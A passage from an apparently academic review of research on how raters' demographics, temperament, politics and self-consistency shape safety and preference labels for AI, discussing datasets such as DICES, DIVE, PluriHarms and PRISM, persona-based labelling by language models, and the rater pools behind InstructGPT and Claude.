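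Safety experts at Google had also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent of the conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 per cent it was the reverse. The experts write the guidelines for such tests, so they may have applied rules that the crowd didn't know. The gap is much larger than most differences between groups of raters in these studies, which suggests that training and instructions can matter more than who the raters are.

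Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed ratings of all 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Among the 104 people who rated this conversation, 70 per cent of Black raters and 36 per cent of white raters called it unsafe. The reply contains no rude words, so a rater has to connect "lynching tree" with the history of racist murder in the United States to see why it might be unsafe. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and only 23 Black and 25 white raters judged it, so the gap can't be taken as typical.

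To look for patterns across all the conversations, they used multilevel models. In simplified form, the model for rater i and conversation j is

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + e$$

Here α is the overall level, αᵢ is the rater's tendency to answer "unsafe", and γⱼ is how unsafe people generally find the conversation. Each X records whether the rater belongs to a certain group, each β is the effect of belonging to it, and e is noise. Unlike the trait regression in *PluriHarms*, this model has a term for the individual rater, so it doesn't treat thousands of ratings as if each came from a different person.

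| What the model includes | Variance explained by group membership and round of data collection | Variance explained with individual raters and conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and conversations only | 0% | 58.8% |
| Also demographic groups and round | 28.1% | 60.4% |
| Also interactions with ethnicity | 29.7% | 60.4% |

The 28.1 per cent includes the effect of the round in which the ratings were collected, so it is not the share that demographics alone explain. Homan and colleagues found their largest differences between rounds. The third round had different conversations, with more unsafe ones among them, and mostly different raters. The last column is a better guide to what group membership adds. Adding demographics and the round to a model that already included the individual raters and conversations raised the variance explained by only 1.6 percentage points.

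Ethnicity and gender had a clear effect only in combination. East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. Grouping all Asian women together would have hidden both results.

Ethnicity also interacted with the severity of harm in a conversation, which experts had graded from benign to extreme for about half of the conversations. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying unsafe rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones, while white raters' chance rose by 11 percentage points. However, this result depends on ten Indigenous raters from very different communities. Indigenous raters without a college education, an even smaller group, were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the credible interval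 of 0.79 to 15.71 is compatible with no difference.

The results on age are unusable as they stand, because the paper states in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues fitted a version of the model in which each rater could respond more or less strongly to the expert-graded harm, which bears directly on w, the weight that a rater gives to hostile content. This improved the model's predictive score by 39 points, while adding interactions with ethnicity to the basic version improved it by 6. So raters seem to differ in how strongly they react to harm, and demographic groups capture little of that difference. Both gains are modest for a score summed over about 56,000 ratings, and the variance explained hardly changed in either case.

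The filter for careless raters may have reduced these differences. The researchers removed 31 people, and one of the warning signs was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They checked each case by hand, but someone with sincere but unusual views could still have looked careless.

### One's own view and other people's in ratings of AI images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present a third dataset, DIVE, for which they asked people separately about their own judgement and other people's. It contains ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups.

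The design is only partly crossed, because each rater saw about 50 of the 1,000 images. But the researchers divided the images at random among the raters in each group, and together the raters in a group saw 936 images on average. Differences between groups therefore can't be due to one group having seen much worse images.

Each rater gave two scores from 0 to 4. The first question was "How harmful or offensive do you find this image?" The second asked how harmful or offensive other people would find it. The table shows the average scores.

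| Raters | Own view | Other people's view |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Generation Z (18–27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Millennial (28–43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Generation X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Every group thought other people would mind the images more than they did themselves. The groups also differed less on the second question. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and white raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20.

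This resembles Sydnor's finding that people recognise rudeness about equally but differ in how they feel about it. A developer who wants raters to agree could therefore ask about the average person's reaction, while one who wants to know whom an output bothers should ask about the rater's own. Rastogi and colleagues label the question about the rater's own reaction "harm to you", but the question is less personal than that, because a rater could find an image offensive for demeaning somebody else without feeling hurt herself. The narrower gaps between groups on the question about other people also don't show that the groups predicted those people's reactions correctly. They may share the same stereotype of a sensitive public.

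Even the larger gaps between groups are small for individuals. If you pick a woman and a man at random, there is a 55 per cent chance that the woman gives the higher score for her own view, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For a Black and a white rater, the figure is 57 per cent.

Raters who shared a background didn't agree much either. On an index where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, all the raters together scored 0.24. Among groups defined by more than one demographic trait, Black raters of Generation Z were the most distinctive, scoring 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. Most disagreement therefore remained even within this narrow group.

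The researchers then simulated ordinary safety tests by repeatedly drawing five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that one group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each usually flagged 24 to 28 (about 6 per cent) that raters outside their group usually passed. For violent or sexual images, splitting raters by age made little difference. Modest gaps in the average ratings changed the verdict on a small number of images, much as in the worked example above.

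These results may understate the effect of temperament. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to see harmful content, and they let raters skip an image after reading the prompt. The people most distressed by such content probably did not take part, or skipped the images that would have upset them most. The choice of images tends to overstate the effect, because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had disagreed.

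Groups may also use the rating scale differently, which would violate measurement invariance. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* proposes measures of how closely a group's scores follow the severity of a violation, and applies them to public datasets of safety ratings. These measures could show whether a group with a higher average score distinguishes more finely between mild and serious violations or just picks higher numbers.

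### Experience of abuse and politics across the datasets

The evidence conflicts on how experience of abuse affects ratings. In *PluriHarms*, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. But Homan and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Kumar and others, in which 17,280 people rated social media posts and those who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a post toxic. The two measures may capture different things, because suffering abuse isn't the same as watching it happen to others. The tasks also differ, and a rater who has grown used to insults may still worry about what an assistant could help someone do.

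There is little evidence on how raters' political views relate to their judgements of AI material. DICES and DIVE did not record raters' political views, and the "political affiliation" questions in DICES are about the chatbot's reply. The available evidence comes from *PluriHarms*, where liberal raters gave lower harm ratings than conservative ones. In Sap's study, by contrast, conservative workers were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about vulgar ones.

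Li and colleagues write that women in their sample tended to be more liberal, but by their own coding, the correlation of 0.22 means that men tended to be more liberal. If they had reversed the political scale by mistake, the effect of political views on harm ratings would be reversed too. This is unlikely, because the same scale shows conservatives as more religious and straight people as more conservative, as one would expect from other surveys. The error is probably in the sentence about women.

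The difference between the two studies could have several causes. The best-supported one is a difference in content, because the direction of the political difference also changed with content within Sap's study. Few of the *PluriHarms* requests resemble an attack on a racial minority, and many concern crime, weapons, sex or fraud. Conservatives may be stricter about these for the same reasons that they are stricter about swearing. If content is the cause, conservatives should be relatively lenient about discriminatory requests, but *PluriHarms* lists no significant interaction between politics and discrimination. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the study has so few requests of any one kind.

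The question raters were asked may also matter. Workers in Sap's study judged whether a text was offensive, while raters in *PluriHarms* judged how harmful it would be to give someone a helpful answer. A liberal rater could detest racist language and still think that adults should be free to ask about drugs or guns.

The statistics also measure different things. Sap's figures are simple correlations, so they include everything that goes with being conservative. The regression in *PluriHarms* compares people who differ in politics but are alike in education, experience of toxicity and the three value factors. Conservatives who share a typical liberal's attitude to authority and tradition are unusual, and their ratings may be a poor guide to those of conservatives in general.

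To separate these explanations, researchers would need raters with known political views to score the same assistant's racist replies and its crude but non-racist replies on the same question.

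## Whether the differences are stable and whether traits predict them

Li and colleagues had each rater score each request only once, so an odd score might reflect either a firm opinion or a lapse of attention. Temperament is supposed to be stable, so if it affects a rater's labels, she should lean the same way when she sees the same output again. Her temperament should also predict her labels, at least roughly.

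### What a second rating can show

Intra-annotator agreement is how far a rater agrees with herself when she scores the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites *Consistency is Key*, a 2025 paper by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues that uses this agreement to disentangle the variation in labels. Suppose two raters disagree about the insulting percentage answer. If each repeats their verdict a month later, they probably have different tastes or understand the question differently. If both change their verdicts at random, we can learn little about either of them from their first disagreement.

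This problem also arises in surveys. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Converse found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Repeat ratings also show how much anyone could hope to predict. Suppose each score consists of the rater's lasting view of the item plus noise from the occasion. The largest share of the variance that a lasting trait could explain is then

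$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{variance of lasting views}}{\text{variance of lasting views} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the noise is independent each time, this lasting share of the variance equals the correlation between the first scores and the repeat scores. With a correlation of 0.6, even a perfect questionnaire could explain at most 60 per cent of the variance. Noise of that size wouldn't account for the weak results for traits, though. The traits measured in *PluriHarms* explained 2.3 per cent of all the variance, which would be less than 4 per cent of the lasting part.

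Some judgements of AI outputs are quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language-model answers on five-point scales for form, meaning and an overall score. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Different annotators agreed less well, with a correlation between two people's scores of 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning, so some of the disagreement about meaning is probably a lasting difference between people. But the annotators were not judging harm, and scores can also change little because most of them fall on one or two points of the scale.

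*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) proposes that changes in one annotator's labels are a kind of training data, so instability need not be only error.

### Similar requests, different scores

Few preference datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in *PluriHarms* and PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. A program turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar any two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in *PluriHarms*, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings were 15 or more points apart.

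By this rule, 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (136 of 683), as were 36 per cent in *PluriHarms* (240 of 673). Neither figure measures only how often people contradict themselves.

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and only 44 had identical replies from the same model. In most of the others, the rater had given different scores to two different replies to the same prompt, as raters are supposed to do.

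The PRISM figures also conflict with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give an average gap of 23.7 points across all pairs, which is hardly possible if 80 per cent of the pairs differ by less than 15. An appendix describes a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs, of which 55 per cent were inconsistent. That pool is probably the source of both the average gap and the finding that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of her pairs. The researchers matched this pool by prompt and report no check that the replies were the same, so most of its pairs may be different replies to the same prompt.

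The *PluriHarms* figure is based on seven pairs of requests, which almost all of the 100 raters scored. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was more harmful than the other. The table shows how many raters contradicted themselves, either by scoring the two requests more than 30 points apart in the first three pairs or by scoring the milder request more than 15 points higher in the other four.

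| Pair of requests | Average harm scores | Raters who contradicted themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by bank executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Winning the trust of under-12s, or of teenagers, online | 86 and 80 | 3% |
| Cruelty to a cat, mild or graphic | 68 and 74 | 10% |
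| Objects used for self-injury, with or without a safety motive | 63 and 68 | 11% |
| Pupils' grades, or their wider personal details | 28 and 51 | 7% |

The 15-point rule ignores the difference between the two groups of pairs. In the researchers' detailed counts, about 220 pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points. In 106 of these, the rater gave the higher score to the more harmful request, so nearly half of the "inconsistent" pairs were sensible judgements.

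The three equivalent pairs are a better test. On these, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

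Even here, some of the gaps may have good reasons. Raters as a group scored the two reactor requests 15 points apart, perhaps because raising power output sounds like an engineer's job. Adding more raters would not cancel out this shared response to wording. For the app, the averages differ by only one point although 22 per cent of raters gave the two versions very different scores, so some must have scored the first version higher and others the second. This looks more like noise, but one version includes the words "without exploiting them", which some raters may have taken seriously.

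### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 exact repeats in PRISM one by one. The gaps between scores ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They sorted the cases into the types described earlier and added one more, the constructed preference, which a person assembles from whatever seems important at that moment.

They attributed 25 cases (57 per cent) to non-attitudes. One person wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the same reply each time, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to the same correct explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find.

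Fourteen cases (32 per cent) were constructed preferences. In one, a chatbot was asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and replied that it had no strong opinion. The same rater scored this reply 87 and 54 on two occasions, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one and evasive on the other.

Four cases were measurement artefacts. In one, a chatbot repeated a user's question word for word, and the user gave this useless reply scores of 1 and 47, probably without reading it. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion, where a rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement about people who lead insurrections.

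These percentages describe only the 44 cases the researchers selected, in which a person's two scores for the same reply were at least 15 points apart. They can't show how often people gave a repeated reply the same score. The greeting is one example of a nearly meaningless rating, and it doesn't show that such ratings are common.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They decided whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, and took the type of content into account. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes and regard this as support for their scheme, but their criteria made that result very likely. The person who scored the greeting may have been judging it as part of a longer conversation, or may have changed her idea of what a score of 50 meant.

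An insult gives raters more to react to than a greeting does, so hostile outputs should produce fewer non-attitudes. They could still produce many constructed preferences, which arise when several reasonable standards conflict. For example, the percentage answer is correct and brief but insulting, so a rater might choose it when she is in a hurry and reject it after an unpleasant meeting. In the simple model of a score, her weight on hostility (w) would then vary from day to day around an average that depends on her temperament, and a single comparison would be a poor guide to that average.

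### Why less consistent raters gave lower harm scores

The 13-point difference in harm scores between more and less consistent raters doesn't come from the 15-point rule. Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, which they based on 36 harm themes, such as child harm and privacy. Three language models assigned requests to themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every rater and every theme with at least five requests, they calculated

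$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of her scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are more alike than her scores in general, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference. The more consistent half of raters, those below the median ratio, gave higher harm scores. The correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm score was strong, at −0.65.

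Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences. But requests within a theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, because Li and colleagues deliberately generated mild and severe versions of the same topic. A rater who gives 5 to a question about buying a gun legally and 95 to a request for a smuggling guide has high variance within the weapons theme, but may have read both requests more carefully than a rater who gives 90 to anything about guns.

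The ends of the scale create another difficulty. Scores can't go above 100, so a rater who finds nearly everything in a theme very harmful has little room to vary. If the average of her scores in the theme is m, their variance can't exceed

$$m(100 - m)$$

The variance can be at most 2,500 when the average score is 50, but only 900 when the average is 90. Dividing by a rater's general variance corrects for this only if her other scores are equally close to the top of the scale.

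In an invented example, two raters make no errors and rank ten requests in the same order. Five requests belong to a dangerous theme and five are milder. The harsh rater gives 100 to all the dangerous ones and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 to the others. The lenient rater gives the dangerous ones 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and gives 0 to the rest. Both sets of scores have the same overall variance, but for the dangerous theme the harsh rater's inconsistency ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is 0.45. The lenient rater looks less consistent only because her scores for that theme had room to differ.

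The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect. If the milder requests also formed a theme, the lenient rater would look perfectly consistent there, and the two effects would cancel out. In *PluriHarms* the top of the scale probably matters more, since every theme is a kind of harm and the most harmless requests may belong to none. The seven pairs above fit both effects, since contradictions were rarest for the bank executives, near the bottom of the scale, and for the child-grooming requests, near the top. But seven pairs are few, and people may simply find extreme cases easier to judge.

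So lack of room to vary could explain some of the 13-point gap, but the published figures don't show how much. A researcher could find out by repeating the analysis with requests that nearly everyone scores near the middle or, better still, by asking the raters to score the same requests again. Until then, the claim that unreliable raters are more permissive remains uncertain.

Filtering out the less consistent raters also changes fewer verdicts than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They write that it flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 differed from those of the whole pool when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 differed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent figure seems to add these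 counts, which makes 28 verdicts. Filtering alone would change only the 17, or about 11 per cent. Any rule that kept the harsher raters would flip some borderline verdicts, whether or not those raters were more reliable.

None of 13 rater traits, including age, politics, experience of online toxicity and the three psychological factors, significantly predicted the inconsistency ratio at the 5 per cent level. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, by 0.04, but this could easily be chance. Consistency seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater. In the fitted model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that traits left unexplained, and differences between raters for about a ninth.

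Removing inconsistent raters is therefore unlikely to change the pool's mix of politics or age much, but it may make the pool stricter. It is unknown whether this would also remove anxious or conflict-avoidant people, because *PluriHarms* measured neither trait.

### Inattention and better statistical models

Inattention probably explains more of the raters' inconsistency than Ghafouri and colleagues allow. They argue that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items sensibly, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. However, they give no figures for the people who passed. Everyone in the *PluriHarms* data had passed Li and colleagues' checks, which supports this argument, but people who skim can pass such checks. Skimming would also produce more contradictions on technical requests than on simple ones, as in the reactor and app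 examples.

Another objection is that statisticians already have tools for dealing with unreliable raters. They can give each rater a separate noise level, as in the extended Bradley–Terry models, or add effects for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, reword a question that people misread, and keep a genuine but unusual preference. A single noise level can't show which remedy is needed.

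That argument is sound. They also claim that ordinary noise models can't easily handle errors that are all in the lenient direction. This is less convincing, because a model can include each rater's strictness and noise level and allow the two to be correlated. The evidence for leniency also depends on the inconsistency ratio, so it is affected by that ratio's problem at the top of the scale.

The cheapest remedy is to have raters label some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five people produce 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, and repeating 5 per cent adds 250 dollars to a bill of 5,000 dollars. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by the results would produce better reward models.

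To study temperament, researchers would need to have raters judge both hostile and courteous outputs more than once. If a conflict-avoidant rater penalised insults in both January and March while her scores for courteous answers varied, her dislike of hostility would be a lasting difference. None of the studies described so far has tested this.

### Traits compared with a person's own ratings

Predicting a person's labels from her group can involve the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern in group averages holds for each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues applied the term to annotation in the title of a 2023 paper, which Yuan and colleagues cite as evidence that demographics leave substantial differences between individual annotators unexplained. Likewise, in the ratings of AI images described earlier, the average gap between women and men poorly predicted how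 any particular woman and man would differ.

Li and colleagues tested a different source of information, a rater's own earlier scores. They randomly split the 150 *PluriHarms* requests into 100 examples and 50 test requests, then asked language models to predict how harmful people would find the test requests. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

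| What GPT-4.1 had to go on | Average error |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 26.3 |
| Other requests with their average ratings | 25.4 |
| A written profile of the individual rater's values | 23.3 |
| Other requests with the individual rater's own ratings | 19.6 |

Random guesses were off by 38.6 points on average. The margin of error on each of GPT-4.1's results is just over one point, so the average ratings helped it little or not at all, while the person's own ratings clearly helped. The other language models that Li and colleagues tested also all did better with individual ratings than with average ones, and GPT-5's average error fell to 19.5 points.

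GPT-4.1 wrote the profile of values from the person's own 100 ratings, so the profile is not a separate measure of traits. It performed worse than the raw examples, presumably because the summary left things out. Li and colleagues did not test predictions from the questionnaires alone, so the table does not directly compare traits with past ratings as predictors.

The predictive value of traits can be compared indirectly with that of a person's own ratings. In the researchers' regressions, adding traits to the features of the requests raised the variance explained from 27.3 to 30.7 per cent, which reduces the typical error by about 2 per cent. Replacing average ratings with the person's own reduced GPT-4.1's average error by 23 per cent. The two calculations use different methods and measures of error, so the ratio between these reductions means little. But the regressions had an advantage,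 because the researchers fitted and assessed them on the same ratings, whereas GPT-4.1 had to predict scores it had not seen.

A rater's past ratings help predict her later ones partly because they show how strict she is. If her scores run 20 points above the average, a model needs only a few examples to raise all its predictions for her. This improves predictions of harm scores but not of choices between two answers, because her strictness shifts her scores for both answers equally.

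A rough calculation suggests that strictness accounts for a little over a third of the total improvement. If raters' average scores follow a bell curve, the 13-point gap between the two halves of raters and the correlation of −0.65 imply that these averages have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Correcting for strictness alone would then lower GPT-4.1's error from 25.4 to about 23.3 points. The rest of the improvement would come from how people use the scale and what they particularly object to. Their particular objections matter for preference labels, but Li and colleagues did not measure them separately.

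The result also bears on the worry about non-attitudes. If people's scores had been mostly random, their ratings of 100 requests could not have improved predictions for the other 50. Most raters must have had some consistent outlook, at least during the task. However, if they scored all 150 requests in one sitting, a passing mood would also make their scores consistent.

An average error of 19.6 points is still large, and noise limits how far it can fall. The same person's scores for similar requests in *PluriHarms* differed by 16.3 points on average. If those differences were pure noise, even a perfect model of each person's lasting views would be off by about 11.5 points on a single score. The true limit is probably lower, since some of the similar requests did differ in how harmful they were.

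A questionnaire is useful to a developer mainly before a rater has scored anything. If every new rater started by scoring the same short set of items, a rater's scores on them would probably predict her later labels better than her age or politics would. The set would have to include insults to predict how she will react to them.

### Language models told to play a rater

If traits determined labels, a developer with too few conflict-avoidant raters might ask a language model to label text as a conflict-avoidant person would, by giving it a persona (a description of an imaginary person). Several teams have used personas to label text, though none of the studies below included conflict orientation in their personas.

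The labels depend on the persona, and the effect is repeatable. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) gave two small models, Mistral and Qwen, 1,000 short personas, such as a sceptical project manager or a retiree in Auckland who likes barbecues. With each persona, the models judged whether the 571 posts from Sap's second study were toxic. The labels varied far more across personas than across repeated runs without a persona. When the researchers ran 30 of the personas another 30 times each, the personas whose labels had agreed most with the human majority ranked highest again almost every time.

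A persona effect can be repeatable without being realistic. Fröhling and colleagues looked at the personas that agreed most and least with people. At these extremes, character seemed to matter more than demographics, but in opposite ways for the two models. Critical and sceptical personas agreed well with people when Qwen played them. When Mistral played them, personas who gave or sought advice agreed well, and competitive, oppositional ones agreed poorly. The pattern should not have reversed if the models were reproducing how human temperament affects labels.

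The researchers also added the word "black" or "conservative" to neutral personas and compared the average toxicity scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Qwen | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |
| African American English | Qwen | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |

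All the differences are under a tenth of a point. Only Qwen's results for anti-Black posts matched the human pattern with statistical significance, and Mistral's differed in the opposite direction. Among Sap's human raters, by contrast, conservatism was clearly linked to lower scores for the anti-Black posts in the first study.

The personas had larger effects on a few posts. Qwen's Black personas scored one friendly greeting containing a reclaimed racial slur 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did. Sap and colleagues similarly found that conservative raters rate such posts as more racist. A single word in a persona may therefore affect labels mainly when the post contains an obvious cue about the same identity.

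People with feeling personality types tend to label more tweets as hate speech than thinking types do, but in Yuan and colleagues' study, models playing these types showed the opposite tendency. The models also magnified small differences between personality descriptions. ENFP and ESFP differ by one letter, but Qwen's labels for the two types disagreed on 63 per cent of some 20,000 tweets. Its labels for INTJ and ISTJ, two thinking types that also differ by one letter, disagreed on only 8 per cent.

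Yuan and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the effect of personality, because the 16 types lay much further apart in a statistical map of the model's labels than in a map of the human ones. The comparison probably overstates the exaggeration, because each human type had about 18 members and averaging smooths out individual quirks, whereas each persona gave one fixed set of answers. But averaging can't explain why the thinking and feeling types swapped places.

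Political personas come closer to human behaviour. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a political questionnaire while playing each of 200,000 personas. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme answers, 100 from each corner of a chart with economic and social axes. The models then played these personas while judging whether posts and memes were hateful.

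Adding a persona barely changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B classified 80.8 per cent of text posts correctly without a persona and 81.3 per cent on average with one. But the personas differed in how often they called a post hateful. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 36.7 per cent of posts with economically left-wing, socially libertarian personas and 31.5 per cent with right-wing, authoritarian ones. Personas with similar politics also agreed with each other more than with those with opposing politics, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

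The posts in this test that attacked anyone attacked groups such as Black people, Muslims and women, so the extra flags from left-wing personas are consistent with how Sap's liberal raters reacted to anti-Black posts. They don't match the *PluriHarms* result that liberals gave lower harm scores, but those raters judged requests to an assistant, and most of the requests weren't about minorities. On posts that attacked political groups, Civelli and colleagues found that personas tended to defend their own side and play down attacks on the other. This is similar to the finding that American voters considered insults more uncivil when they came from the opposing party.

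Civelli and colleagues compared the labels produced with personas to those in existing datasets, not to labels from people who hold each ideology, so a gap of five percentage points could be too large or too small even if it is in the right direction. They also chose the most extreme personas, which would exaggerate the differences among ordinary raters. They cite Hu and Collier, who found that personas often explain less than 10 per cent of the variance in subjective labels.

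All three teams used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and newer models may imitate people better. Civelli and colleagues' results suggest that larger models distinguish more sharply between ideologies, but they could be exaggerating the real differences.

The *PluriHarms* data would allow a stricter test. A researcher could give a model each real rater's questionnaire answers, withhold that rater's ratings, and check whether the model predicts them with a smaller error than the 25.4 points GPT-4.1 was off by with average ratings. This would also provide the traits-only comparison missing from Li and colleagues' results.

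## Preference data and models trained on different people's labels

A rater's dislike of insults affects users only if it influences the trained model. Developers choose the raters, combine their labels and fit a model to the result, and each of these steps can reduce or remove a difference between raters.

### Whom the laboratories hired

The best-documented rater pool is the group of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The researchers gave candidates a screening test and checked how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, looking for about 75 per cent agreement on both. They also graded answers the candidates had written, and asked them for which topics or cultural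 groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

A test like this favours people who judge as the researchers do. If the researchers disliked insults more than most people, a candidate who minded them less would score poorly. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes such screening as standard, with developers keeping only labellers who agree closely with experts.

However, the screening did not make OpenAI's labellers agree with each other more. Those who passed agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3 per cent.

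Nineteen of the labellers answered an anonymous survey. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. Three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a degree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21 labellers from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, who were more likely to be white and American. So the pool changed a great deal between two projects at the same company. Neither survey covered temperament or politics.

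The instructions to the InstructGPT labellers also changed between training and evaluation. They had to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and harmlessness included treating people with kindness and respect. A labeller could therefore choose the insulting percentage answer for its brevity during training and reject it in the final evaluations. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told labellers to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and the answer can depend a lot on the labeller's temperament.

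Later disclosures are less detailed. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) audited the public documents for six families of language models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found no further information from OpenAI about its labellers after InstructGPT. Anthropic had described the crowdworkers for its 2022 research, all of whom were based in the United States and 68 per cent of whom were white. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it said only that outside companies manage the people who compare outputs and test the models. Google said that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects for the first Gemini, but did not say whether these included preference data.

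Anthropic's 2022 workers could also say how strongly they preferred an answer. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Raters who tend to report strong preferences would then supply more of the training data, but each strong preference would count no more than a moderate one.

### PRISM and the choice of topic

Academic datasets include much more information about their raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted them to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with chatbots and gave 68,371 scores to individual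 replies. Every score is linked to an anonymous profile, so researchers can rank the models separately for different samples of participants.

Two groups could rank the models differently without having different tastes, because participants wrote their own prompts. Suppose everyone gives model A 80 points for recipes and 50 for politics, and gives model B 70 and 60. If four fifths of one group's prompts are about recipes, that group gives A an average of 74 and B an average of 68. If four fifths of another group's prompts are about politics, its averages are 56 for A and 62 for B. The groups rank the models in opposite orders even though they would give every reply the same score.

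Temperament could produce this kind of difference. Someone who enjoys arguments may raise contentious subjects and push back, and so get different replies than someone who politely asks for a recipe. Adjusting for the topic would remove only part of the problem, since two people can ask about immigration in very different tones. To isolate taste, researchers need everyone to rate the same replies, as in DICES, but then raters are judging conversations they might never have started.

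### Single scores and pairwise choices

Developers also decide whether raters score answers one at a time or choose between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared the two formats on 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset, each a conversation with two possible replies. Half the items were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the two or said that neither was better. Two people judged each item.

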